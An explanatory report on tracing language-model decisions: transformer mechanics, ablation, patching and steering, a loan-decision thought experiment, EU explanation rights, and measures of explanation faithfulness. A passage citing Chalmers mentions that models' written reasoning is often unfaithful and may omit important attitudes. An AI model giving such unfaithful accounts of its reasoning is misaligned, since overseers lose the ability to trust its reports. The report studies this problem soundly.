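# Traceable decisions in language models, and whether the traces are faithful

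## What a language model computes and where a decision lies in it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. For any passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the program again. Chatbots and coding assistants work this way. People who depend on the output often want to follow it back, step by step, to causes and reasons that a person can check. A record that lets them do so is called a trace, and it is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed to reach its output. A "decision" here means an output that could have been different, whether or not any deliberation was involved.

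### One prompt, from text to next word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. Most people would continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". So does GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that is small enough for researchers to analyze in detail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains much of how the model produces this answer.

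A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the example prompt "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The prompt is now a row of vectors, one per position.

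From here on, each position carries a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. The sum may consist of hundreds of numbers per position in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). A model's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it holds there while processing a text. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same.

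Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel (12 per layer in GPT-2 small). For a given position, a head computes a "query" vector from that position and a "key" vector from the same position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share that its position gets, and the shares add up to one. The head then mixes "value" vectors from those positions in these proportions and adds the mixture to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

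output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · V · O, summed over all positions j up to i

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, a(i, j) is the share that position j gets, and V and O are weight matrices that determine what the head copies. Two other matrices produce the queries and keys, which determine where it copies from. Because no position can draw on later ones, only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out for a 32-layer model of the same general design. The model predicts the next token from that last position.

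In the prompt about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found heads that detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Other heads carry that information to the final word, "to", where it lowers the share of attention "John" gets. A third group, the "name movers", then gives "Mary" the largest share (0.59 on average) and copies the name into the final position's running sum.

The second part of each layer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is called a neuron. A neuron responds to a particular pattern in the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its value. Elhage and colleagues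 note that an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the final matrix, the logit for "Mary" equals the contribution of the starting vector plus the direct contributions of all the heads and MLPs. We can therefore calculate how much each part added directly, but this leaves out its effects through other parts. The heads that lower the share of "John" act through the name movers, so a tally of direct contributions would understate their effect.

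The model converts logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(w) = exp(z(w) / T) / Σ exp(z(v) / T), summed over all tokens v

where z is the logit and T is a setting called temperature. Over 100,000 sentences built like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of 3.56 between the logits of the right and the wrong name. At T = 1 a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1. The right name came out ahead of the other in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability was nevertheless only 49%, because all the other tokens in the vocabulary take a share as well (John might have given a drink to "the" cashier).

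The last step is choosing a token. The software can take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. Raising the temperature setting spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the most probable token has a probability of 73.27% at a lower temperature and 22.26% at a higher one, where four other tokens are close behind, even though the logits are the same in both cases. A complete explanation of why a sampled token appeared therefore includes the temperature and a random number, neither of which is in the model's weights.

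### Why known weights do not amount to an explanation

A programmer could handle the prompt about Mary and John with three instructions: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-2 small as following this procedure, but they had to infer it from experiments on the model's heads, because no part of the model contains it as a written instruction. The description is also only approximate. When they inserted a sentence that repeated Mary's name, both names occurred twice, so the three instructions would have produced no output. The model still ranked the right name above the wrong one about 77% of the time.

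Some of the 26 heads in their account reliably lower the logit of the right name, and the output reflects the balance between these heads and the ones that raise it. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces errors in balancing parentheses to a similar competition, in which faulty mechanisms overshadow sound ones. A model can therefore give the wrong answer even when a sound mechanism is present and active, which matters for anyone who hopes to find "the rule" behind an output.

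An engineer who has a language model's files has every weight, can log every activation, and can in principle repeat the computation exactly. This is in one sense a complete causal record, but it explains little because training produced the weights by adjusting them on large amounts of text, and nobody wrote them with a purpose that an inspector could look up. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this as "grown, not built". Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a transformer to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

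Even with full access to a model's numbers, it is hard to say what they mean. Individual neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts, so *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looks for more readable units, called features, in the combined activity of many neurons. Before pruning, the resulting map of a single output token can have millions of links, even for a short prompt. The map also doesn't explain why the attention heads gave each position the share of attention they did.

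### One token, one answer, one action

So far, "decision" has meant the choice of one token. A person who asks why a bank refused her a loan means something larger. She may mean the answer, which is all the text the model wrote, or the action, which is what the bank's system did. A hypothetical case shows how much these can differ.

Suppose a bank uses an agent, which is a language model together with software that turns some of its output into actions, such as looking up a credit file or recording a verdict. The agent reads an application and writes a letter. The letter begins "Unfortunately" with probability 0.6, and 98% of the letters that begin this way refuse the loan. It begins "We" with probability 0.4, and 30% of those letters refuse the loan ("We regret" rather than "We are pleased"). All the other letters grant it. This applicant's letter reads "Unfortunately, we are unable to offer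 you this loan".

At the level of the token, the model may have produced "unable" largely because "Unfortunately" came a few words earlier. The applicant's income and debts may have had little effect at that point, because a random draw had already settled the outcome at the first word. She could learn almost nothing about her application from a trace of the word "unable", even if the trace were accurate in every detail.

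The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Ferrando and colleagues give this as the chain rule of probability. The probability of a refusal is the sum of these products over every wording that amounts to a refusal. In this case it is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 0.71, so given the same file, the model would refuse the loan in about seven runs out of ten and grant it in the other three. An explanation of the refusal has to identify what raises or lowers that total. It also requires a person to decide which wordings count as a refusal, because a letter that asks for more documents can be read either way. If the model writes out reasoning before the letter, the answer can depend on that text too.

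The action can have yet another cause. Suppose the credit lookup failed and returned a blank, so the model's letter asked for documents. The application was still open after 30 days, and the bank's software records all such applications as refused. The bank has now refused the loan, although the model never wrote a refusal. The deciding step was a rule in ordinary code, which anyone with access could read. An account of this action has to include every run of the model, what each tool returned, and what the surrounding software did. A claim that a system's decisions are "traceable" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which level it refers to.

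### Changing the computation to see what follows

Logged activations show what was present in a computation. To find out what affected the output, researchers intervene by changing an input or an activation, running the rest of the computation, and comparing the new output with the original. Ferrando and colleagues write the result as f(x | do(c = h)), the output on prompt x when the researcher sets component c to h. The main interventions differ in where h comes from.

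To ablate a part of a model, a researcher replaces its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues preferred the average, because later parts of the model may rely on a typical non-zero value, and zeros can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so that a head's output still carried the information that some name belonged there, but not which one. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the gap between the right and the wrong name shrank by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name now did so. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part did nothing in the original run.

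Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with an activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with its saved value. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that activation carried information about the landmark. A patching result always concerns the difference between two particular prompts. Here both prompts are in English and call for a place, so the patch preserves that shared information, whereas an ablation could have disrupted it. If the saved activations came from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure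 would locate information about the prompt's language instead.

A researcher can copy a healthy activation into a damaged run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, or a damaged activation into a healthy run to test whether the activation it replaces is necessary. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes an early experiment of the first type, on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In a close variant reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), adding random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers could then restore activations a few adjacent layers at a time and see which ones made "Seattle" likely again.

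The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. If the damaged prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron brings back "Prize", but restoring the head does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Damaging the head during a run on the original prompt, however, does destroy the answer. A trace based only on the restoration test would therefore include the neuron but omit the head.

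Steering pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction without changing its weights. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added the result to the activations of a new prompt. Without the addition, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With it, the model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A similar vector for weddings raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90% in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The method works better in some cases than in others, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) looks for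 the reasons in the geometry of the activations.

Steering also works in a large commercial model. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up a single feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the altered model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. This is good evidence that the feature can influence an answer about money, but no evidence that it plays any part in the unaltered model's answer to the same question.

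## What it would mean for every decision to be traceable and justified

Some software already meets the demand for traceable decisions. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a decision tree, a program that asks fixed questions in order and branches on the answers. This one has three nodes:

1. Is the applicant's yearly income at least €30,000? If not, refuse the loan.
2. Do her debts exceed 40% of her yearly income? If so, refuse the loan.
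3. Has she missed a payment in the past 12 months? If so, refuse the loan. If not, grant it.

An applicant earns €34,000 and owes €17,000. She passes the income test, but her debts equal 50% of her income, so the program refuses the loan. The program's trace has one line for the income test and one for the debt test.

The trace is complete because the program stopped before it reached her payment record, and nothing else affected the result. It is readable because she can check both lines against her own bank statements. It is causal because she would have passed the debt test with debts of €13,600 or less. It is repeatable because the same figures always produce the same refusal, even if a regulator runs the program again years later.

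The causal property can be hard to test when a second cause would have produced the same decision. Suppose the loan applicant had also missed a payment. Paying off her debts would not have got her the loan, because the program would then have refused her for the missed payment. Her debts still caused the actual refusal, but a test that only compares decisions would miss this. The same problem arises in GPT-2 small, where other heads took over when researchers ablated the name movers. Anyone can identify the actual cause in a decision tree by checking which branch the program took, but a language model has no such branch to check.

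### The same demand on a language model

How much of this a language model could provide depends on whether the decision is a token, an answer or an action.

| Level of decision | Complete | Readable | Causal | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Yes: engineers can log every activation | No: the log consists of numbers, and any summary leaves some out | Only after interventions show which parts mattered | Yes, with the same weights, text, settings and random number |
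| A whole answer | One log per token covers the answer given, but not the other answers the model could have given | The text is readable, but the computation behind it is not | Only by comparing many runs, since the answer is one draw among many | Only if the software saves every random draw |
| An action | Only if the surrounding software logs every model run, tool result and rule | In part: a programmer can read the rules in ordinary code | In part: engineers can replace a tool's result and rerun the rest | Only if the software also saves what the tools returned |

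The tree's trace can be both complete and readable because the whole program fits on an index card. A readable trace of a language model has to omit something, and someone has to decide what. A developer can split a task into recorded steps, which makes the action easier to follow, but what happens inside each call to the model remains unexplained.

### Four premises

People who want language models to match the tree rely, often without spelling it out, on four premises:

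1. People can break the decision into nodes, few enough to follow.
2. They can state the content of each node correctly.
3. The stated nodes caused the output.
4. Each node is a good reason for the step it leads to.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold, as some variations on the bank show.

Suppose the bank replaces its tree with a program that adds up 5,000 small items from the applicant's financial history and refuses the loan if the total is too low. Every item is correctly named, was included in the sum, and has some bearing on repayment. The applicant's total falls short by far more than any single item contributes. No single addition decided the refusal, and any list short enough to read would omit most of what did. Treating each addition as a node would not help, because nobody could follow 5,000 of them.

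Now suppose the bank keeps the tree, but the column labeled "applicant's debts" contains the debts of her whole household. The node did cause the refusal, and household debt may be an acceptable reason, but the label is wrong, so she will waste time disputing a figure the program never used. Researchers have many chances to make this kind of mistake with language models, because they have to infer the names of internal parts from what those parts respond to.

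A trace can also give the wrong cause. For example, a program might refuse every loan applicant from a certain postcode, and separate software might then write one of them a letter citing her high debts. Her debts really are high, and high debt is a good reason to refuse a loan. But the program would still refuse her if she paid them off, and would approve her if she moved to a different postcode.

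Finally, the bank could put the postcode rule in the tree itself, as an openly labeled node. The rule would still be a bad one, even though the trace would be as complete, readable, causal and repeatable as before and an applicant could see which rule led to her refusal.

The premise about good reasons also needs to be stricter, requiring that the steps together support the decision, with nothing important missing. Our first applicant might have savings of €50,000, which the tree doesn't check. A low income and high debts are each good reasons to hesitate, but a sensible lender would still grant her the loan.

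### Log, explanation and justification

"Traceable" often covers three things that a bank could supply separately. A log lists what happened, in order. An explanation identifies what made the difference to the outcome. A justification shows that the decision was right, or at least permissible, by some standard.

The failed credit lookup shows how much a log, an explanation and a justification can differ. The log would list each event from the blank result to the recorded refusal. The explanation is that a failed lookup and a rule about open applications led to the refusal. Neither justifies the refusal, because a failed lookup has no bearing on whether the applicant would have repaid. Suppose the bank then discovers that she owes three times her yearly income, and that its lending rules would have required a refusal anyway. The bank now has a justification, but her debt played no part in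 the refusal.

A faithful trace can therefore make a decision look worse. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of a postcode rule has received a good explanation and can use it to challenge the decision. For her, being able to do so may be the main value of the trace.

In mathematics, by contrast, how someone reached a result often doesn't matter. If a language model states that 2,047 is not a prime number because it equals 23 × 89, anyone can do the multiplication. The claim is justified whether the model memorized the factors, calculated them or guessed, because the check doesn't depend on where they came from. The same is true of a long proof if a person or a proof-checking program can verify each line.

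Courts fall somewhere in between. Suppose a judge hears a dispute over a rental deposit and feels within minutes that the tenant should win. She then reads the statute, finds that it supports the tenant, and writes an opinion that any appeal court would uphold. The opinion justifies the ruling, but it is an incomplete account of how she reached it because it leaves out her initial instinct. The legal argument may still have influenced her, since she might have changed her mind if she had found no sound argument for the tenant. An appeal court can decide whether the ruling was lawful without knowing any of this.

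### Whether a justification is enough

If we accept the judge's opinion without examining her brain, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. In a column for the Indian business newspaper Mint, a partner at the law firm Trilegal goes further and argues that the demand is counterproductive. He says that models asked to explain themselves produce plausible stories, and that research on their internals is too slow to keep up with new models. He would rather have people set rules that a system must never break, monitor its behavior, and intervene when it crosses a limit. The operator of an AI agent that trades currencies, for example, needs to know that the agent stays within set risk thresholds, but doesn't need to know why it made a particular trade. He accepts that explanations have some place, but thinks they will always be insufficient.

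This works well for a risk limit, which someone can write down in advance and measure afterwards. Loan decisions are harder, because a refusal can be justified on paper and still come from a cause that will produce unjustified refusals later.

Suppose two programs each decide the same 1,000 past applications. One refuses people with high debts. The other refuses people from one postcode, but its letters always cite high debts. A hundred of the applicants live in that postcode, and 90 of them have high debts, as do 10 of the 900 who live elsewhere. Each program refuses 100 people, and the two agree on 980 of the 1,000 cases. In 90 of the postcode program's 100 refusal letters, the applicant does have high debts, which would be a good reason to refuse them. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 letters at random would have about one chance in three of finding nothing wrong.

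Then a developer builds a housing estate in that postcode, and 100 families with low debts move in and apply for loans. The first program grants every loan, and the second refuses them all. Nobody could have predicted this from the 90 sound letters, but someone who knew what caused the refusals could have.

With this many cases, an audit by postcode would have exposed the program, as a defender of the columnist's approach could point out. But an auditor first has to suspect the postcode, and a language model that reads free text can respond to things nobody thought to record, such as the style of a cover letter. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on a similar concern. She argues that a person with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went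 into a decision.

In a case like 23 × 89, the justification is enough because nobody has to trust the system that produced it. It is not enough when people want to rely on the same system for new cases. For example, if the judge always sided with tenants by instinct and could always find a respectable argument, each opinion might survive an appeal, but landlords would still have good reason to want a different judge.

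### A record of beliefs and goals

Even a correct list of the factors behind a decision can leave out whether the system believes something or wants it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that a system might believe that banks often deny loans to a certain group, or might have this as its goal. Both involve the same concepts, but the goal is far more alarming. He argues that we need to know a system's "propositional attitudes", meaning stances such as belief, desire or degree of confidence toward a particular claim.

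He proposes "thought logging", in which a separate program would take the facts about a model's computation, and perhaps about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning the game, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. To avoid a dispute over whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

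A thought log alone would supply nodes and their contents, but an attitude that appears just before another did not necessarily produce it. Chalmers therefore suggests two additions. "Reason logging" would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the earlier one played a substantial role in forming it. "Mechanism logging" would identify the internal mechanisms responsible for an attitude. With both, a log could provide evidence on three of the four premises, but it could not establish that the reasons were good. For example, the chess program might really judge that the queen move wins when it doesn't.

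Chalmers thinks a complete log is probably impossible because the list of attitudes would be infinite, even though the model has a finite number of weights and activations. If a system believes a claim p, it arguably also has a standing disposition to believe "p or q" for every other claim q. For example, a system that believes an applicant earns €34,000 would also be disposed to believe that she earns €34,000 or the moon is made of cheese.

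He suggests several ways to shorten the list. The log could include only attitudes that are currently active, such as a judgment the system is making. It could instead include only those that rank highest on some scale of significance, or only those that match a search. All of these logs would be less complete than the decision tree's trace, and the last two require a person to decide beforehand what counts as significant or what to search for. An auditor who searches for beliefs about income would not find a goal about postcodes.

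Current methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers can train a small program called a probe to detect from a model's activations whether a particular claim is true, such as whether a black piece occupies a certain square in the board game Othello. But they have to choose the claim in advance and know when it is true. Methods that extract features can find things nobody was looking for, though Chalmers notes that these are mostly concepts, not whole claims. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The reasoning that some models write before they answer is already in sentences, but Chalmers thinks it is often unfaithful and likely to omit important attitudes. There is also no complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing and not another. Chalmers expects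 this research program to take decades.

He considers the objection that we could simply explain a model by its algorithm, and concedes that this will often predict behavior better than an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals. But he argues that an algorithmic explanation may be too complex for people to follow, may miss generalizations, and does not give the system's reasons. This complicates the case for looking at hidden causes, since an applicant may not be able to understand the account that best predicts the next decision.

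### What European law requires

An applicant in the European Union also has a legal claim to an explanation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

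The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the referring Austrian court, the information she received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

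That court had appointed an expert. He thought the customer should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court of Justice took a different approach in its ruling of February 27, 2025, holding that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the company believes an explanation would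 reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The tree could meet this standard in a sentence or two: the program refused the loan because her debts exceeded 40% of her income, and debts of €13,600 or less would have passed that test. A full log of a language model's activations would not meet it, even if accurate.

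Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that can also cover decisions in which a person takes part. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*), it concerns decisions that an organization bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so BEUC interprets it as giving way to the GDPR where both would apply.

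It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 did not change that date. The amended *Article 113* lists the parts of the Act with other dates, and Article 86 is not among them, so the right formally already applies. But the same amendments postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, and the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk, to December 2, 2027. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system in the legal sense until then. The amended wording does not settle the point, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027. The GDPR could also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes proposed GDPR amendments that were still under negotiation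 when the AI Act's new dates took effect.

None of these provisions expressly requires an explanation to be faithful to a model's internal computation. Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which an organization could describe without examining the model's internals. The GDPR, as the Court interprets it, comes closer, because the words "actually applied" rule out an invented account. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the real assessment came about, so a letter that cited debts when the result was based on a postcode would not be enough. But the Court's suggestion about changed data concerns inputs and results, and a bank could follow it by rerunning the model with different data. It might find that the model refuses an applicant in seven runs out of ten, but in only two out of ten if her debts are lower.

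That would be true and useful, but it would not show the steps in between. It could also omit the postcode if nobody thought to vary it. The Court requires that a person be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. If a language model reads her entire file, the literal answer is all of it. The ruling concerned a credit score and does not address how to separate the data that such a model reads from the data that affect its answer.

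## What makes an explanation faithful

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful to what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that many researchers do not clearly distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, or test for one and claim to have shown the other.

### Convincing is not the same as correct

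A developer could train a second program on explanations written by people and have it explain each output of a model. The program would learn to write what people tend to write, but nothing in its training would tie its text to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all.

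An explanation can be useful without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight is random.

They therefore want to keep human ratings out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject comparisons with the answers or evidence that people consider correct, because a model can be wrong, and the explanation then has to show how it went wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) follows this division and lists overlap with words that people highlighted as a measure of plausibility.

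### Two programs that never disagree

Two programs each take two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and print their sum. The first adds the units, carries a 1 if necessary, and adds the tens. The second stores the sums of all 10,000 possible pairs and looks up the one it needs. Given 47 and 35, both print 82, and their outputs also match for every other permitted pair.

Some explanations are true of both programs. Both printed 82 because 47 + 35 = 82, both would have printed 83 if the first number had been 48, and in both the first number contributed 47 to the result and the second 35. Other explanations are true of only one program. The adder added 7 and 5, wrote down 2, carried 1 and got 8 tens, while the table program read the cell in row 47, column 35.

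An engineer can tell which of these last two explanations is right by opening the programs, but not by typing in numbers and reading the sums. If she disables the carry from the units to the tens, the adder gets 4,500 of the 10,000 sums wrong, whereas changing one cell of the table makes only one sum wrong. The difference matters to anyone who wants to add larger numbers, because the adder's method extends to 130 + 20 and the table has no cell for it.

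*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses separate names for the two kinds of match. An explanation has behavioral faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its values for each intermediate step match the model's. The carrying account predicts that a program adding 47 + 35 will hold a 12 at some point and then an 8. An inspector would find both numbers in the adder, but not in the table program. In a language model, the corresponding values are activations.

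An explanation that mentions only inputs and outputs can be true without describing the steps between them. A trace also describes those steps, so matching the model's outputs is not enough to make it faithful.

An explanation can be both post-hoc and mechanistic, although writers often contrast the two. It is post-hoc if someone made it for a finished model or answer, using a procedure that played no part in producing the answer. It is mechanistic if it describes the model's internal parts and how they interact, and people test such an explanation by changing those parts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that researchers recover an account of a network's circuits from the trained network, just as they do a list of important inputs. For example, Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small handles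 sentences about Mary and John, three years after OpenAI released the model.

A mechanistic account describes more than inputs and outputs, so it can be wrong in more ways. Someone who had only seen the table program's sums could write a careful but false description of the mechanism it uses to carry. A mechanistic description is faithful only if changing the parts it names has the effects it predicts. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about models whose designers call them inherently interpretable. For example, some researchers treated attention as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

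### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, so they identified three assumptions behind the tests that researchers used. They did not endorse these assumptions, and the simple programs in this report provide counterexamples to all three.

According to the "model assumption", two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. But a program that adds numbers and one that looks up the sums in a table can give the same answers, and correct explanations of their steps must differ.

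The "prediction assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The bank's decision tree refuses two applicants who each owe €17,000, one earning €29,900 at the income test and the other earning €30,100 at the debt test. Both traces are correct, yet a test based on this assumption would count the difference between them as a sign of unfaithfulness.

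Explanations that score each part of the input rely on the "linearity assumption", which holds that some parts matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. In the tree, a debt of €17,000 leads to a refusal if the applicant earns €34,000 but not if she earns €50,000, so the debt's contribution depends on her income.

Researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that a method was not faithful, by finding a case where it broke one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because every explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so anyone who looks for an input where the two differ can expect to find one. They propose asking instead how faithful an explanation is, either for a particular model and task or for a particular range of inputs.

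Whether an explanation of the adder is faithful depends on the range of inputs. An account that leaves out the carry from the units is false in general, but it describes every step correctly for 5,500 of the 10,000 pairs. If the adder is only used on multiples of ten, the account is completely faithful. Gauderis and colleagues likewise define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of inputs, so a claim that an explanation is "faithful" or "80% faithful" is incomplete unless it specifies the distribution.

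### Deleting the words that an explanation cites

If an explanation says that certain words led to an answer, a researcher can delete them and see what happens. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures that are still in use:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the full text, r is the set of cited words, and m is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Suppose a model calls a film review negative with probability 0.90. The probability drops to 0.35 without the cited words and to 0.80 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

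Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different faults. If a reviewer calls a film both "dull" and "tedious" and the explanation cites only "dull", it may do very well on sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness could be close to zero, because "tedious" still supports the verdict after "dull" is deleted. An explanation that cites the whole review does well on both measures but doesn't show which words mattered. For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the amount of text. They delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results.

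Comprehensiveness and sufficiency values mean little without a baseline. On film reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of a text, had values of 0.187 and 0.093. On a fact-checking task, scores taken from the model's attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random scores.

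The same experiments show that the more plausible explanation can be the less faithful one. On the film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME did with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement). But LIME did better on both deletion measures, which means the words it picked had more influence on the output.

### Texts that no model was trained on

People don't write reviews with half the words missing, so a model may respond oddly to one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) credits the most concrete version of this objection to Hooker and colleagues. When the probability falls after a deletion, it is hard to know whether the cause is the loss of the information in the deleted words or the unfamiliar kind of text that remains.

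Hase and colleagues don't think this objection succeeds as it stands. They argue that, for one trained model, the cause of the fall is not in doubt, because the researcher replaced the words and the output changed. Asking what would have happened if the damaged text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

Hase and colleagues add their own argument against such texts. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose a developer trains a model to label single words as positive or negative, and explains its label for "superb" by replacing the word with a placeholder. The placeholder never appeared in training, so the model's response to it depends largely on factors such as the random starting values of its weights. If the model happens to label the placeholder positive, "superb" will seem unimportant. A second model,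 trained on the same words from a different random start, might make "superb" seem decisive. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what people take from them.

Their remedy is to train the model on damaged texts as well, pairing each original with a copy that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens and has the same label. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models were much more robust to deletions. But this only helps someone who can train the model, and an auditor who used it to explain a bank's existing model would end up explaining a different one.

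Another reply is to leave the model unchanged and alter the text so that it still resembles the model's usual inputs, as *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) does. For example, "dull" in a review might be replaced with "gripping". This avoids the damaged text, but the result depends on the choice of replacement, much as a patching result depends on the pair of prompts.

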